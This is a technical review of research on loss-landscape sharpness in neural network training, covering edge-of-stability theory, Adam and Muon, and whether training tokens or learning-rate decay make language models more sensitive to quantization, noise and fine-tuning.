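### Why sharpness rises at all

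Progressive sharpening has no accepted general explanation, though several studies derive it in simplified networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes it as theoretically unexplained.

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) links sharpness to the norm of the output layer. Larger output weights amplify the effect of any change in the earlier layers, which increases curvature. For a two-layer linear network, the paper proves that sharpness rises during nearly all of training, under certain conditions on the data and the starting weights.

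*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* relates the rise to the difficulty of the data. Its smallest network multiplies the input by a weight vector u and the result by a single number v. The paper splits the labels into components dᵢ, each matching a pattern that the inputs carry with strength σᵢ, and defines difficulty as

Q = (d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)² + … .

A dataset is difficult if its labels depend heavily on patterns that are faint in the inputs. At a minimum where the two layers are balanced, v² equals √Q, and the sharpness for N training examples is σ₁²√Q/N plus a second term, which becomes small relative to the first for difficult data.

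Suppose two examples have input patterns of strengths 10 and 1, and both label components are 10. A balanced network that has fitted only the strong pattern has v² = 1 and a sharpness of about 100. To fit the weak pattern as well, v² must rise to about 10. The larger v also multiplies the strong pattern, so the loss curves more sharply in the direction of u that responds to that pattern, and sharpness rises to about 510.

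In the earlier linear network, all input patterns were equally strong, and the largest eigenvalue stopped rising once the network had learned the first singular value. When inputs differ in strength, as in this example, the eigenvalue can keep rising as the network learns weaker patterns. The example also agrees with the explanation based on the output layer's norm, because v is the output layer.

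In the image and speech datasets that the paper tested, the difficulty Q increases with the number of examples, and networks trained on more examples also sharpen more. A larger token budget may have the same effect on a language model, but this is uncertain because the tested networks saw the same examples many times, whereas a language model mostly sees new text.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) offer a third explanation, attributing the rise in sharpness to outlying examples that pull the weights in opposite directions. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* points out that they did not quantify how much sharpening these outliers cause.

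### Small batches and confident predictions

The rule that sharpness settles at 2/η holds only for full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues found that with small random batches, sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value. It was lower when the learning rate was larger or the batches were smaller.

One proposed reason is that random batches make training unstable at a lower sharpness. Suppose the curvature along one direction averages 150 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 100. At η = 0.01, each step multiplies the average squared error by (1 − 1.5)² + (0.01 × 100)² = 1.25, so the error grows even though the average curvature is below the limit of 2/η = 200. With batches four times as large, the standard deviation halves to 50, the factor falls to 0.5 and the error shrinks. For small batches, 2/η is therefore better treated as an upper limit on sharpness than as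 a prediction of its value.

Sharpness also depends on the type of loss. Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, sharpness usually fell at the end of training, because this loss curves less as the network becomes more confident. With two possible answers, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A classifier that fits all its training images with high confidence can therefore end up with low sharpness. This late fall is probably weaker in language-model pretraining, because much of the text is too unpredictable for the model to become confident about every token.

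### Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's step by pᵢ, roughly the root-mean-square size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients take relatively large steps. With Adam, the stability limit applies to the preconditioned Hessian, whose entries are Hᵢⱼ/√(pᵢpⱼ), where H is the ordinary Hessian. The largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian is called the preconditioned sharpness.

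Adam also uses momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones and gives the earlier ones a weight of β₁. On a quadratic of curvature λ, with all pᵢ set to 1, this gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ)xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁.

At the limit of stability, x changes sign at each step and keeps the same size. Setting xₜ₊₁ = xₜ₋₁ = −xₜ gives

λ = (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η).

For the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/(0.1η), or 38/η. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that preconditioned sharpness settled at this value in several image classifiers trained with full-batch Adam. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) independently obtains the same momentum factor. Weight decay hardly changes the limit. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the limit is about 127,000, and a weight decay of 0.1 lowers it by 1.9.

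The average damage from ordinary noise depends on the trace of the unpreconditioned Hessian, which this limit does not directly cap. For example, at a learning rate of η = 0.001 the limit is 38,000, so a weight whose typical gradient is 0.01 can have a curvature of up to 380. If its gradients become ten times larger, its curvature can reach 3,800 at the same learning rate, and noise of a fixed size in that weight can do ten times as much damage.

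Cohen and colleagues observed this in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, where preconditioned sharpness levelled off while ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a small learning rate, each burst of instability produced large gradients, which increased the pᵢ and shrank the steps. This restored stability without moving the weights to a flatter region. When the researchers held the pᵢ fixed throughout training, ordinary sharpness largely stopped rising at the edge.

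The learning rate still influences ordinary sharpness under Adam. At a larger rate, the weights moved to a flatter region after a burst of instability. In an image classifier trained to a fixed loss, smaller learning rates led to higher ordinary sharpness with both full and large batches. Lowering the rate should therefore raise ordinary sharpness under Adam, but the formula 38/η does not give the size of the increase.

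Even under plain gradient descent, the limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue, so the trace can keep rising.

### Measurements in language models

Standard estimates of sharpness need many Hessian products, which require second derivatives that some of the fast routines used to train language models do not support. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses critical sharpness, which can be measured without the Hessian. Critical sharpness is 2/ηc, where ηc is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the optimizer's next update would raise the loss.

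ηc is found by doubling or halving a trial learning rate until the loss crosses its current value, then repeatedly bisecting the interval. The first measurement may start from a poor guess, but each later one takes five or six forward passes.

For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is the curvature along the gradient, so it cannot exceed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the gradient has equal components along both eigenvectors, critical sharpness is 50.5. For Adam, the same relation holds approximately with the preconditioned Hessian. Critical sharpness can therefore change when the gradient changes direction, even if the Hessian stays the same. In an image classifier trained on full batches, critical sharpness stayed almost constant early in training and then jumped, while the largest eigenvalue rose gradually.

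Kalra and colleagues compared the measures on language models with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW on up to 10 billion tokens under a WSD schedule. Preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at somewhat lower values. Training on more tokens during the constant phase therefore did not raise preconditioned sharpness, although ordinary sharpness could still have risen.

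They then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Early in pretraining, the sharpness fell quickly, and it then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It also rose during a further stage of training on 50 billion tokens from a different mixture of text. This shows that progressive sharpening occurs in a model of practical size.

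The rise in sharpness is more certain than the measured values. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, and they had to rebuild Adam's gradient averages over 100 steps because they did not have the originals. More importantly, the learning rate fell throughout both stages after the initial warmup, so the rise could have come from the falling rate, the extra tokens or both.

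In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) estimate preconditioned sharpness directly, using power iteration. In a model with a billion weights, a random starting vector typically has about a thirty-thousandth of its length along the top eigenvector, so the method converges slowly. They instead start from the eigenvector found at the previous training step, because the top eigenvector usually changes little between steps, and need fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step.

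In transformers with billions of weights, Ramasinghe and colleagues found that spikes in the loss coincided with surges in preconditioned sharpness. These surges occurred mostly during warmup, when the rising learning rate lowers the stability limit. Deeper models also had higher curvature. The researchers therefore keep some layers inactive during warmup and switch them on as the learning rate falls and the limit rises. Their results suggest that the stability limit matters in large models as well as small ones, but they concern failures during training rather than the sensitivity of finished checkpoints.

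The limit takes a different form for the Muon optimizer, which equalizes its updates across principal directions. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon without momentum on language models with 22 million to a billion weights. They divided the highest curvature along any weight change of spectral norm 1 by the sum of the gradient's singular values. In the runs they measured, this ratio levelled off near 2/η.

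On a one-dimensional quadratic at the limit, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. These two signs of the edge of stability did not appear together in the Muon runs, where the expected change in loss reached zero while successive updates were still far from reversing each other. With 130 million weights, the expected change also reached zero before the curvature ratio reached 2/η. As with Adam, the limit applies to curvature relative to the gradient, so it does not explain why Li and colleagues found Muon models more sensitive to noise than AdamW models.

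### How a falling learning rate leads into narrower regions

In a checkpoint experiment, Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate partway through training. The loss rose at first but could end up lower once the rate had decayed. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain such results by modeling the loss as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the randomness of small batches throws the weights between the hillsides while they drift downstream. The loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. Lowering the rate shrinks the swings, so the weights settle near the river and the loss drops quickly, as it does at the end of a warmup-stable-decay run.

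Measurements on language models fit this picture. Along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss dips in the middle, as it would between opposite hillsides, but it falls smoothly between two checkpoints from the decay phase. Wen and colleagues suggest that the hillsides come from tokens that are hard to predict and the river from tokens that the preceding text makes nearly certain. This agrees with the formula p(1 − p), which gives high curvature for uncertain predictions and almost none for confident ones.

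The height above the river can be calculated for a simple valley with the cross-section ½λx². If the gradient noise has standard deviation s, the average of x² settles at

ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

With curvature λ = 100 and s = 10, the loss is on average 0.5 above the river at η = 0.01 and 0.026 above it at η = 0.001. The curvature is the same in both cases, so learning-rate decay in a valley of constant width would lower the loss without making the network more sensitive.

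Learning rate decay raises sensitivity if the valley narrows downstream. Wen and colleagues do not assume this narrowing, but progressive sharpening suggests that it often occurs, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* notes that some researchers call the phenomenon a "narrowing valley". Swings across a narrowing valley push the weights back upstream because a swing of a given size raises the loss more where the valley is narrower. Swings lower sharpness in self-stabilization for the same reason. The strength of this push is half the average of x² multiplied by the rate at which curvature rises downstream.

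Suppose the river drops by 2 and the curvature rises by 200 for each unit of distance. The push upstream then balances the slope of the river when the average of x² is 0.02. For s = 10, the weights settle where the curvature is about 171 at η = 0.01 and about 1,997 at η = 0.001, below the limits of 200 and 2,000. Raising s to 14, as smaller batches would, lowers the curvature at η = 0.01 to about 114. In this model, lowering the learning rate weakens the push that kept the weights out of the narrow part of the valley. A higher final learning rate might therefore limit sensitivity.

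The weights also take time to reach the narrower region. To go from a curvature of 171 to one of 1,997, they must move about nine units downstream, and at η = 0.001 they move at most 0.002 units per step. This takes more than 4,500 steps, so a short decay may end long before sharpness reaches its new limit. As the learning rate approaches zero, the limit disappears, but the weights almost stop moving.

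This may help explain a difference between schedules. Wen and colleagues found that returning to a high learning rate after a short WSD decay did little harm, whereas earlier studies had reported a significant loss of performance when the rate rose again after a cosine schedule. They attribute that loss to damage done by the cosine schedule itself. A cosine schedule spends many more steps at low rates, so it could carry the weights further into the narrow part of the valley, where a high rate is unstable. A checkpoint's sharpness would then depend on how far the learning rate falls and how many steps the network trains at the lower rates.

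## Training tokens or learning-rate decay: which raises sensitivity

A longer training run usually gives a network more steps at a low learning rate as well as more tokens. Either could make the finished network more sensitive to weight perturbation. If low learning rates are the cause, a different schedule might be enough to prevent it, but if tokens are the cause, developers can protect a model only by training it for less time or making it larger. Much of the evidence comes from post-training quantization, because researchers can round the weights of public checkpoints without training anything.

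### The case for tokens

Two studies from November 2024 attributed the effect to tokens and fitted formulas to it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded the weights with GPTQ, which rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. Rounding raised the loss more in models trained on more tokens, and less in larger models. They modelled the rise as

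rise = k · (Dᵃ/Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits, and k, a, b and c are positive constants. The formula fitted their results closely, with an R² of 0.97. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the rise depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight.

The formula implies a token budget beyond which more training harms the rounded model. Kumar and colleagues describe the untouched loss with a term B/D^β, which shrinks as D grows, plus terms that do not depend on D. Adding the rise from rounding and setting the derivative to zero gives the best budget:

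D = [βB · Nᵇ · e^(P/c)/(ak)]^(1/(a+β)).

Removing one bit divides this budget by a constant factor, so the harm starts much earlier at low precision. In the experiments, the loss after rounding began to rise at high ratios of tokens to weights. At lower ratios it kept falling, but more slowly than the loss without rounding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it.

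Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints, most of the analysis resting on existing Pythia models. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, stopping at about 206 billion tokens, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their fitted formula is

rise = 0.017 · D^0.525/(N^0.226 · P^5.50).

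Doubling the number of training tokens raises the damage by 44 per cent, and doubling the number of weights lowers it by about 15 per cent. Doubling both therefore raises it by 23 per cent, whereas the formula from Kumar and colleagues gives almost no change. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by nearly five.

Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated their results to much larger training runs. They predicted that rounding to 4 bits would raise the loss by 0.2 after about 17 trillion training tokens for a model with 70 billion weights, and after about 48 trillion for one with 405 billion. The joint formula above gives 0.30 for the second case, so these predictions probably come from separate fits for each number of bits. They also predicted severe damage from 2-bit and 3-bit rounding at 100 trillion tokens, a budget they thought likely by 2025 or 2026. That is almost 500 times the largest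 budget in their Pythia data, although they report that a formula of the same form also fitted public Llama and Qwen models.

Neither study separated the effect of training tokens from that of the learning-rate schedule. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule and set the peak rate by model size, so a larger budget also meant more steps at every low rate. The Pythia checkpoints all came from partway through their runs, so a later checkpoint came after more tokens and at a later point in the schedule.

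Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change a lot between neighbouring checkpoints early in training and very little later. They argue that a network whose weights are still moving widely must tolerate changes of that size, while rounding pushes a late network's weights outside their recent range. But a lower learning rate also makes weights move less, so the observation again fits either cause, more training tokens or learning-rate decay.

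### Public models during the constant phase

A warmup-stable-decay run can separate the effect of training tokens from that of learning-rate decay, because the model processes most of its tokens at a constant learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, used such runs to challenge the explanation that more tokens raise sensitivity. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six public model families to 3 and 4 bits. The models had up to 32 billion weights, and the longest run covered 15 trillion tokens. They measured quantization error as the rise in loss after rounding, divided by the loss before rounding.

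Their clearest case is SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight language model. Its developers held the learning rate at 0.0002 for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it over roughly the last trillion. Quantization error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly flat for the rest of the constant phase and then climbed sharply as the rate fell. The formula from Ouyang and colleagues predicts that the damage from quantization would more than triple between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

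Dividing by the untouched loss slightly exaggerates the climb, because that loss also falls during decay. If it fell from 2.5 to 2.4, the same rise from rounding would give an error only 4 per cent larger.

The OpenSci models, with 1.3 billion weights, showed the same surge during decay at very different token budgets. In the OLMo 2 family, error grew gradually during a long cosine decay and then rose steeply during a short linear decay. The OLMo developers also switched to a higher-quality data mixture for the short decay, which could explain part of the steep rise.

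The Amber and Apertus families were less regular. Amber's 4-bit error jumped after a brief spike in its validation loss, for reasons Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, which may come from numerical problems in the rounding or the weights. In both families, error still increased as the learning rate fell.

Scores on 12 benchmarks showed a similar but noisier pattern for SmolLM3. The researchers divided the drop in accuracy by the share of questions the unrounded model got wrong. This measure rises as the model improves, even if the drop stays the same. For example, a five-point drop is 12.5 per cent of the errors at 60 per cent accuracy and 16.7 per cent at 70 per cent. The benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence than the losses.

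SmolLM3's later training stages are also hard to explain by token count alone. Training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, a further stage on reasoning data greatly increased it, and supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it again. Sensitivity therefore fell in some stages even though every stage added tokens. The data and the learning rate also changed between stages, so no single cause clearly explains the results.

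### The same pattern under random noise

Rounding steps scale with the largest weights, so a change in those weights could produce the pattern in SmolLM3 without any change in curvature. Rofin and colleagues provide a check by adding Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 0.00001, to every weight at every checkpoint.

They measured the change in the model's predictions instead of the rise in its loss. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the noisy and original models give every possible next token the same probability, and positive otherwise. For small noise its average is approximately

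½σ² · tr(F),

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each weight. The divergence has no first-order term, so a large gradient cannot distort it as it can distort the noise test based on loss. On the other hand, it also counts changes that improve the predictions.

Rofin and colleagues averaged the divergence over ten noise draws per batch and 4,000 text samples. In Pythia-14M, which is small enough to measure sharpness directly, the divergence closely tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue throughout pretraining. The two might not agree as closely in larger models, because the divergence averages over all directions rather than measuring only the sharpest one.

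The divergence rose during pretraining in all five model families tested. In the two that used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, SmolLM3 and Apertus, it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. A change in rounding steps therefore cannot fully explain SmolLM3's rise in quantization error.

Rofin and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational and does not establish that decay causes the rise. To test this directly, they trained two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant phase for 2,000 more steps. The learning rate stayed constant for one copy, while for the other it stayed constant for 1,000 steps and then decayed linearly to zero. Sensitivity was similar in the two copies throughout and even seemed to fall slightly.

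This result counts against the decay explanation, but the decay was probably too short to be a fair test. It covered 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in the original run. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so each weight could move only about 0.1 during the decay. Judging by the curvature calculation for a narrowing valley, a short decay can also end before the weights reach a sharper region. Rofin and colleagues also note that they trained on a different dataset from the original, which could have affected the result.

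### Cooling down one model at several budgets

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran a more informative test on a smaller model, a transformer with 160 million weights. They trained it on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text, at a peak learning rate of 0.003. They branched off extra copies at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, while the learning rate was still constant, and lowered the rate to zero on each.

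Quantization error rose only slightly while the learning rate was constant but jumped on every branch as the rate decayed. After decay, all the branches had comparable error under 4-bit rounding, even though the longest run had processed about eight times as many tokens as the shortest. The formula from Ouyang and colleagues predicts that the damage triples over this range. Two other rounding methods gave similar trends.

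Unlike public checkpoints, these runs provide causal evidence. At each branching point, the copy and the main run start from the same weights. The copy then becomes much more sensitive after relatively few additional tokens, while the main run's sensitivity changes little over many more tokens.

The paper leaves unclear how long the decays lasted, but the result does not depend much on their length. It is given as both 1,900 steps and 10 per cent of training, but 10 per cent of the full 190,000-step run would be 19,000 steps. If every decay lasted 1,900 steps, the branches differed in tokens but not in time spent at low learning rates. If each decay lasted a tenth of its run, the branches differed in both, and neither difference noticeably raised the error.

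Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment on models with 70 and 160 million weights. With a cosine schedule, the damage from rounding grew noticeably with the token budget, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. Because the schedule changed how the damage depended on tokens, a formula containing only tokens, weights and bits cannot describe both sets of runs.

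Models trained at higher peak learning rates also had lower quantization error when the token budget was fixed and every run's rate decayed to zero. Peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 led to similar losses before quantization, but rounding the weights raised the loss less in the model trained at 0.003. The researchers found the same ordering in OLMo 2 7B after training it on 250 billion tokens at four different rates and lowering the rate over another 50 billion.

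In the 160-million-weight models, rounding moved the weights farther after training at a high learning rate than after training at a low one, so smaller rounding steps cannot explain why the high-rate models were more robust. The loss surface around those models was flat enough that the larger perturbation did less damage. The learning rate ended at zero in every run, so sensitivity also depends on earlier parts of the schedule.

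A cosine schedule doesn't always produce the more sensitive model. One cosine run had a much higher peak learning rate than the warmup-stable-decay run it was compared with, and it ended with both a lower loss and a lower quantization error. However, its damage from 3-bit rounding began to rise near the end of training, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues attribute to the very low learning rates of the final steps.

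They also tested whether larger gradients could explain the surge, because the gradient norm tends to rise towards the end of training. AdamC, a variant of AdamW that reduces this rise, also changed the weight norms but gave almost the same quantization error as AdamW. So neither the gradient norm nor the overall weight norm seems to drive the surge by itself.

### Curvature before and during decay

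If curvature causes the damage, it should change little while the learning rate is constant and rise as the rate decays. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace, the sharpness and the 25 largest eigenvalues during the 160-million-weight runs, using 100 held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens.

At a constant learning rate, the largest eigenvalue rose for a while early in training, but the others stayed small and the trace stayed stable. During decay, all 25 eigenvalues rose and the trace climbed abruptly. The trace followed a path very similar to that of quantization error. Higher peak learning rates led to lower trace and sharpness at the end of training, in line with the rounding results.

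Kalra and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness stayed near its limit while the learning rate was constant, but this did not show whether ordinary curvature kept growing. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace apparently did not grow.

In the two-layer linear network, the trace keeps rising during training, while the largest eigenvalue soon stops rising. The language model trained at a constant learning rate showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its largest eigenvalue rose while its trace stayed stable, even though the model was still learning. Learning more structure may still make language models more sensitive, but something seems to offset this at a constant rate, possibly the randomness of small-batch training, which pushes weights away from regions of high curvature.

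The trace estimates come from a sample of only about 200,000 tokens, and parts of the spectrum could change while the trace stays stable. Still, measurements of rounding error, noise and curvature all indicate the same change at the start of decay, and the noise measurements come from a different research group.

### Why sensitivity still grew in runs that ended at zero

Springer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against explaining the rise in sensitivity by learning-rate decay alone. They acknowledge that their public checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as tokens. But every run in their noise experiment ended at a learning rate of zero, and noise still did more damage to the models trained on more tokens, so a difference in the final learning rate cannot explain that increase.

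The experiments differ in several other ways, however:

| Experiment | Weights | Tokens per weight | Schedule and peak rate | Perturbation | Effect of more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 30 million | 133–4,267 | Cosine, 0.0003 | Gaussian noise | Sensitivity grew |
| Kumar and colleagues | 30–220 million | 7–867 | Cosine, 0.0006 for the smallest model | Rounding | Sensitivity grew |
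| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, branches | 160 million | 75–625 | Constant, then decay to zero, 0.003 | Rounding | Little change |
| SmolLM3, constant phase | 3 billion | Up to about 3,300 | Constant, 0.0002 | Rounding and Gaussian noise | Little change after an early rise |

Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight model on up to 4,267 tokens per weight, nearly seven times the highest ratio in the 160-million-weight runs. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the 30 million excludes token embeddings and the 160 million includes them. More training tokens might raise sensitivity only at ratios beyond the range that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues covered. Their 70-million-weight model offers some support for this, because it had more than twice as many tokens per weight as the larger model at any given token budget, and its sensitivity did grow under a warmup-stable-decay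 schedule.

SmolLM3's sensitivity grew little up to about 3,300 tokens per weight, but those checkpoints came from before the decay, so they may not count against this idea. A high learning rate can keep the weights out of sharp regions that they would enter once the rate fell. Two checkpoints from the constant phase might therefore be equally robust but differ after identical decays. The branches of the 160-million-weight model test for this difference, but only up to 625 tokens per weight.

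A cosine schedule stretches with the length of the run, so a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates. In the experiments of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate was below a tenth of its peak for the final 18 per cent of each run, which is about 0.7 billion tokens in the 4-billion-token run and 24 billion in the 128-billion-token run. The longer run therefore had 32 times as many of these steps in which to move into a sharper region. In a linear decay of 1,900 steps, the 160-million-weight model would process only about 0.1 billion tokens below a tenth of the peak rate.

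Time spent at low learning rates could therefore explain both the growth in sensitivity that Springer and colleagues observed and the difference between cosine and warmup-stable-decay runs. But in their design this time increases exactly in proportion to the token budget, so their results cannot show whether the extra tokens or the extra time at low rates raised sensitivity.

Springer and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for every budget, a tenth of the peak in the 160-million-weight runs. Their limit on preconditioned sharpness was therefore about ten times higher than in those runs. Their models may have spent most of training below that limit, while the 160-million-weight model reached its own limit early.

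On this account, more training raises sensitivity until the network reaches the limit, and after that only lowering the learning rate raises it further. SmolLM3 fits this pattern despite its low learning rate, with an early rise in sensitivity followed by a long plateau. An early phase of 100 billion tokens would be only one per cent of its constant-learning-rate phase, but would cover most of the range that Springer and colleagues studied. Nobody has measured how close their models came to the limit, so the account is still a conjecture.

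None of these three sets of controlled runs retuned the peak rate for each budget. Developers may do so, and the best rate can be lower for a larger budget, as it was for the AdamW models of Li and colleagues. A larger budget would then raise sensitivity indirectly, by leading the developer to choose a lower rate. The growing sensitivity of Li and colleagues' Muon models could therefore come from either the additional training or a lower rate.

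Gaussian noise of fixed size and GPTQ rounding can give different trends, because rounding steps change with the weights and GPTQ compensates for part of the damage. If rounding moved the weights less in the longer runs, quantization error on the 160-million-weight branches could stay the same even if their sensitivity to fixed noise grew. The noise results for SmolLM3 make this less likely, but they cover the constant-learning-rate phase, not a series of cooled-down copies.

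The results support learning-rate decay as a cause of sensitivity. In the controlled runs, decay raised both quantization error and curvature within a small number of tokens, and changing the peak learning rate altered sensitivity at a fixed token budget. The 2024 formulas do not hold as general laws, because the same increase in tokens can do very different amounts of harm under different schedules. Tokens may still have an effect in small models trained on thousands of tokens per weight, where the growth in sensitivity under cosine schedules could come from tokens, from time at low learning rates, or from both.

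### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment to separate the two causes would have to vary the token budget and the length of the decay independently. The 30-million-weight model of Springer and colleagues would be a good choice for it, because its sensitivity clearly grew and it takes little compute to train.

A researcher could train the model once at a constant learning rate and branch off copies that finish at totals of 20, 50 and 128 billion tokens. For each total, one copy would lower the rate to zero over its last 1 billion tokens and another over its last 16 billion. The two copies would have processed the same number of tokens but trained at low rates for very different lengths of time. All copies should use the same mixture of data throughout.

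If training on more tokens raises sensitivity, copies with equally long decays should become more sensitive as the total budget grows. If spending longer at low learning rates raises it, the copy with the 16-billion-token decay should be more sensitive than one with a shorter decay at every total budget. Both effects could occur together, and the effect of a longer decay might grow with the budget. This would happen if longer training moved the weights towards sharper regions that they can enter only at a low learning rate.

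Repeating the whole set of runs at peak learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.003 would test the conjecture about the stability limit. If the conjecture is right, then at the lower peak tokens should matter more, and preconditioned sharpness should still be below its limit when the decay begins. Each copy should be tested with noise of fixed absolute size, noise proportional to its weights, and 4-bit rounding, and the training should be repeated with several random seeds.

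The copies at each peak learning rate share one constant-rate run, so training both sets would take about 356 billion tokens per seed. Springer and colleagues used 252 billion for their six runs at this model size.

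## Fine-tuning models that have been trained for longer

Unlike random noise and rounding, fine-tuning changes a network's weights to reduce the loss on a new dataset, so the new task influences both the size and the direction of the change. How much pretrained ability the network loses depends on how far the weights move and how strongly the pretraining loss curves along that path.

Let Δ be the total change in the weights, and κ(s) the directional curvature of the pretraining loss at a fraction s of the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Taylor's theorem then gives the exact damage:

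rise in pretraining loss = gᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖² ∫₀¹ (1 − s) κ(s) ds.

If the curvature is constant, the integral is κ/2, as in the earlier formula. If it rises linearly from the old weights to the new ones, ending at twice its starting value, the damage is a third larger than the estimate based on the checkpoint's curvature alone. Such a rise would explain why, after fine-tuning on news articles, Springer and colleagues found more damage than the quadratic formula predicted. A later checkpoint can therefore forget more because its weights move farther, its curvature is higher at the start, or its curvature rises faster along the way.

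### Instruction tuning and image tasks

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, taken between 0.04 and 3.1 trillion tokens into training. Some runs trained the model to answer requests (instruction tuning), using either the Anthropic-HH or the TULU dataset. Others used LLaVA, a framework that connects a language model to an image encoder and trains it to follow instructions about pictures. For each checkpoint, the researchers tried several learning rates and kept the one that did best on the fine-tuning task.

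The scores for instruction following came from AlpacaEval, in which a larger language model judges whether a model's answer is better than a reference answer. The reference answers came from an OLMo-1B model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The scores for general ability came from standard multiple-choice benchmarks.

The base model improved throughout pretraining, but the instruction-tuned model did not. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions, and did worse on the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag. It performed about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought almost no benefit after fine-tuning.

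After LLaVA training, the average score on five image benchmarks kept rising with the number of pretraining tokens. But later checkpoints lost more of their ability on text. On PIQA, this loss outweighed the gain from the extra pretraining, which is an instance of catastrophic overtraining.

These differences are small and are based on three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint. The repeated runs show how much the result varies between fine-tuning runs, but not how much it varies between pretraining runs, since all the checkpoints come from the same one. The pretraining learning rate was also lower at the later checkpoints, so learning-rate decay could have caused the reversal.

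Springer and colleagues found no reversal in OLMo-2-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B had processed about 2,300 per weight at its best checkpoint. A model with seven billion weights would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so the result doesn't show that larger models avoid the reversal. The two models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the only reason their results differ.

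*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), which also reports fine-tuning a series of checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, found only part of this pattern. With longer pretraining, loss on held-out Anthropic-HH text fell steadily, while loss on a different set of chat data levelled off or rose slightly. Chat models made from later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the one made from the final checkpoint.

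### Small models at fixed and tuned learning rates

To remove the difference in pretraining learning rate, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-million-weight models from their noise experiment, all of which had finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero. They used ten datasets, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), Python code, questions about social situations (SIQA) and several classification tasks. They measured forgetting on C4, the web text used for pretraining.

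With the fine-tuning learning rate fixed, fine-tuning on every dataset raised C4 perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. The weights moved about the same distance regardless of pretraining length, so the larger increases must come mostly from the shape of the loss. At high enough learning rates, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as the pretraining token budget grew, and it began rising at a smaller budget when the rate was higher. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task sometimes followed the same pattern.

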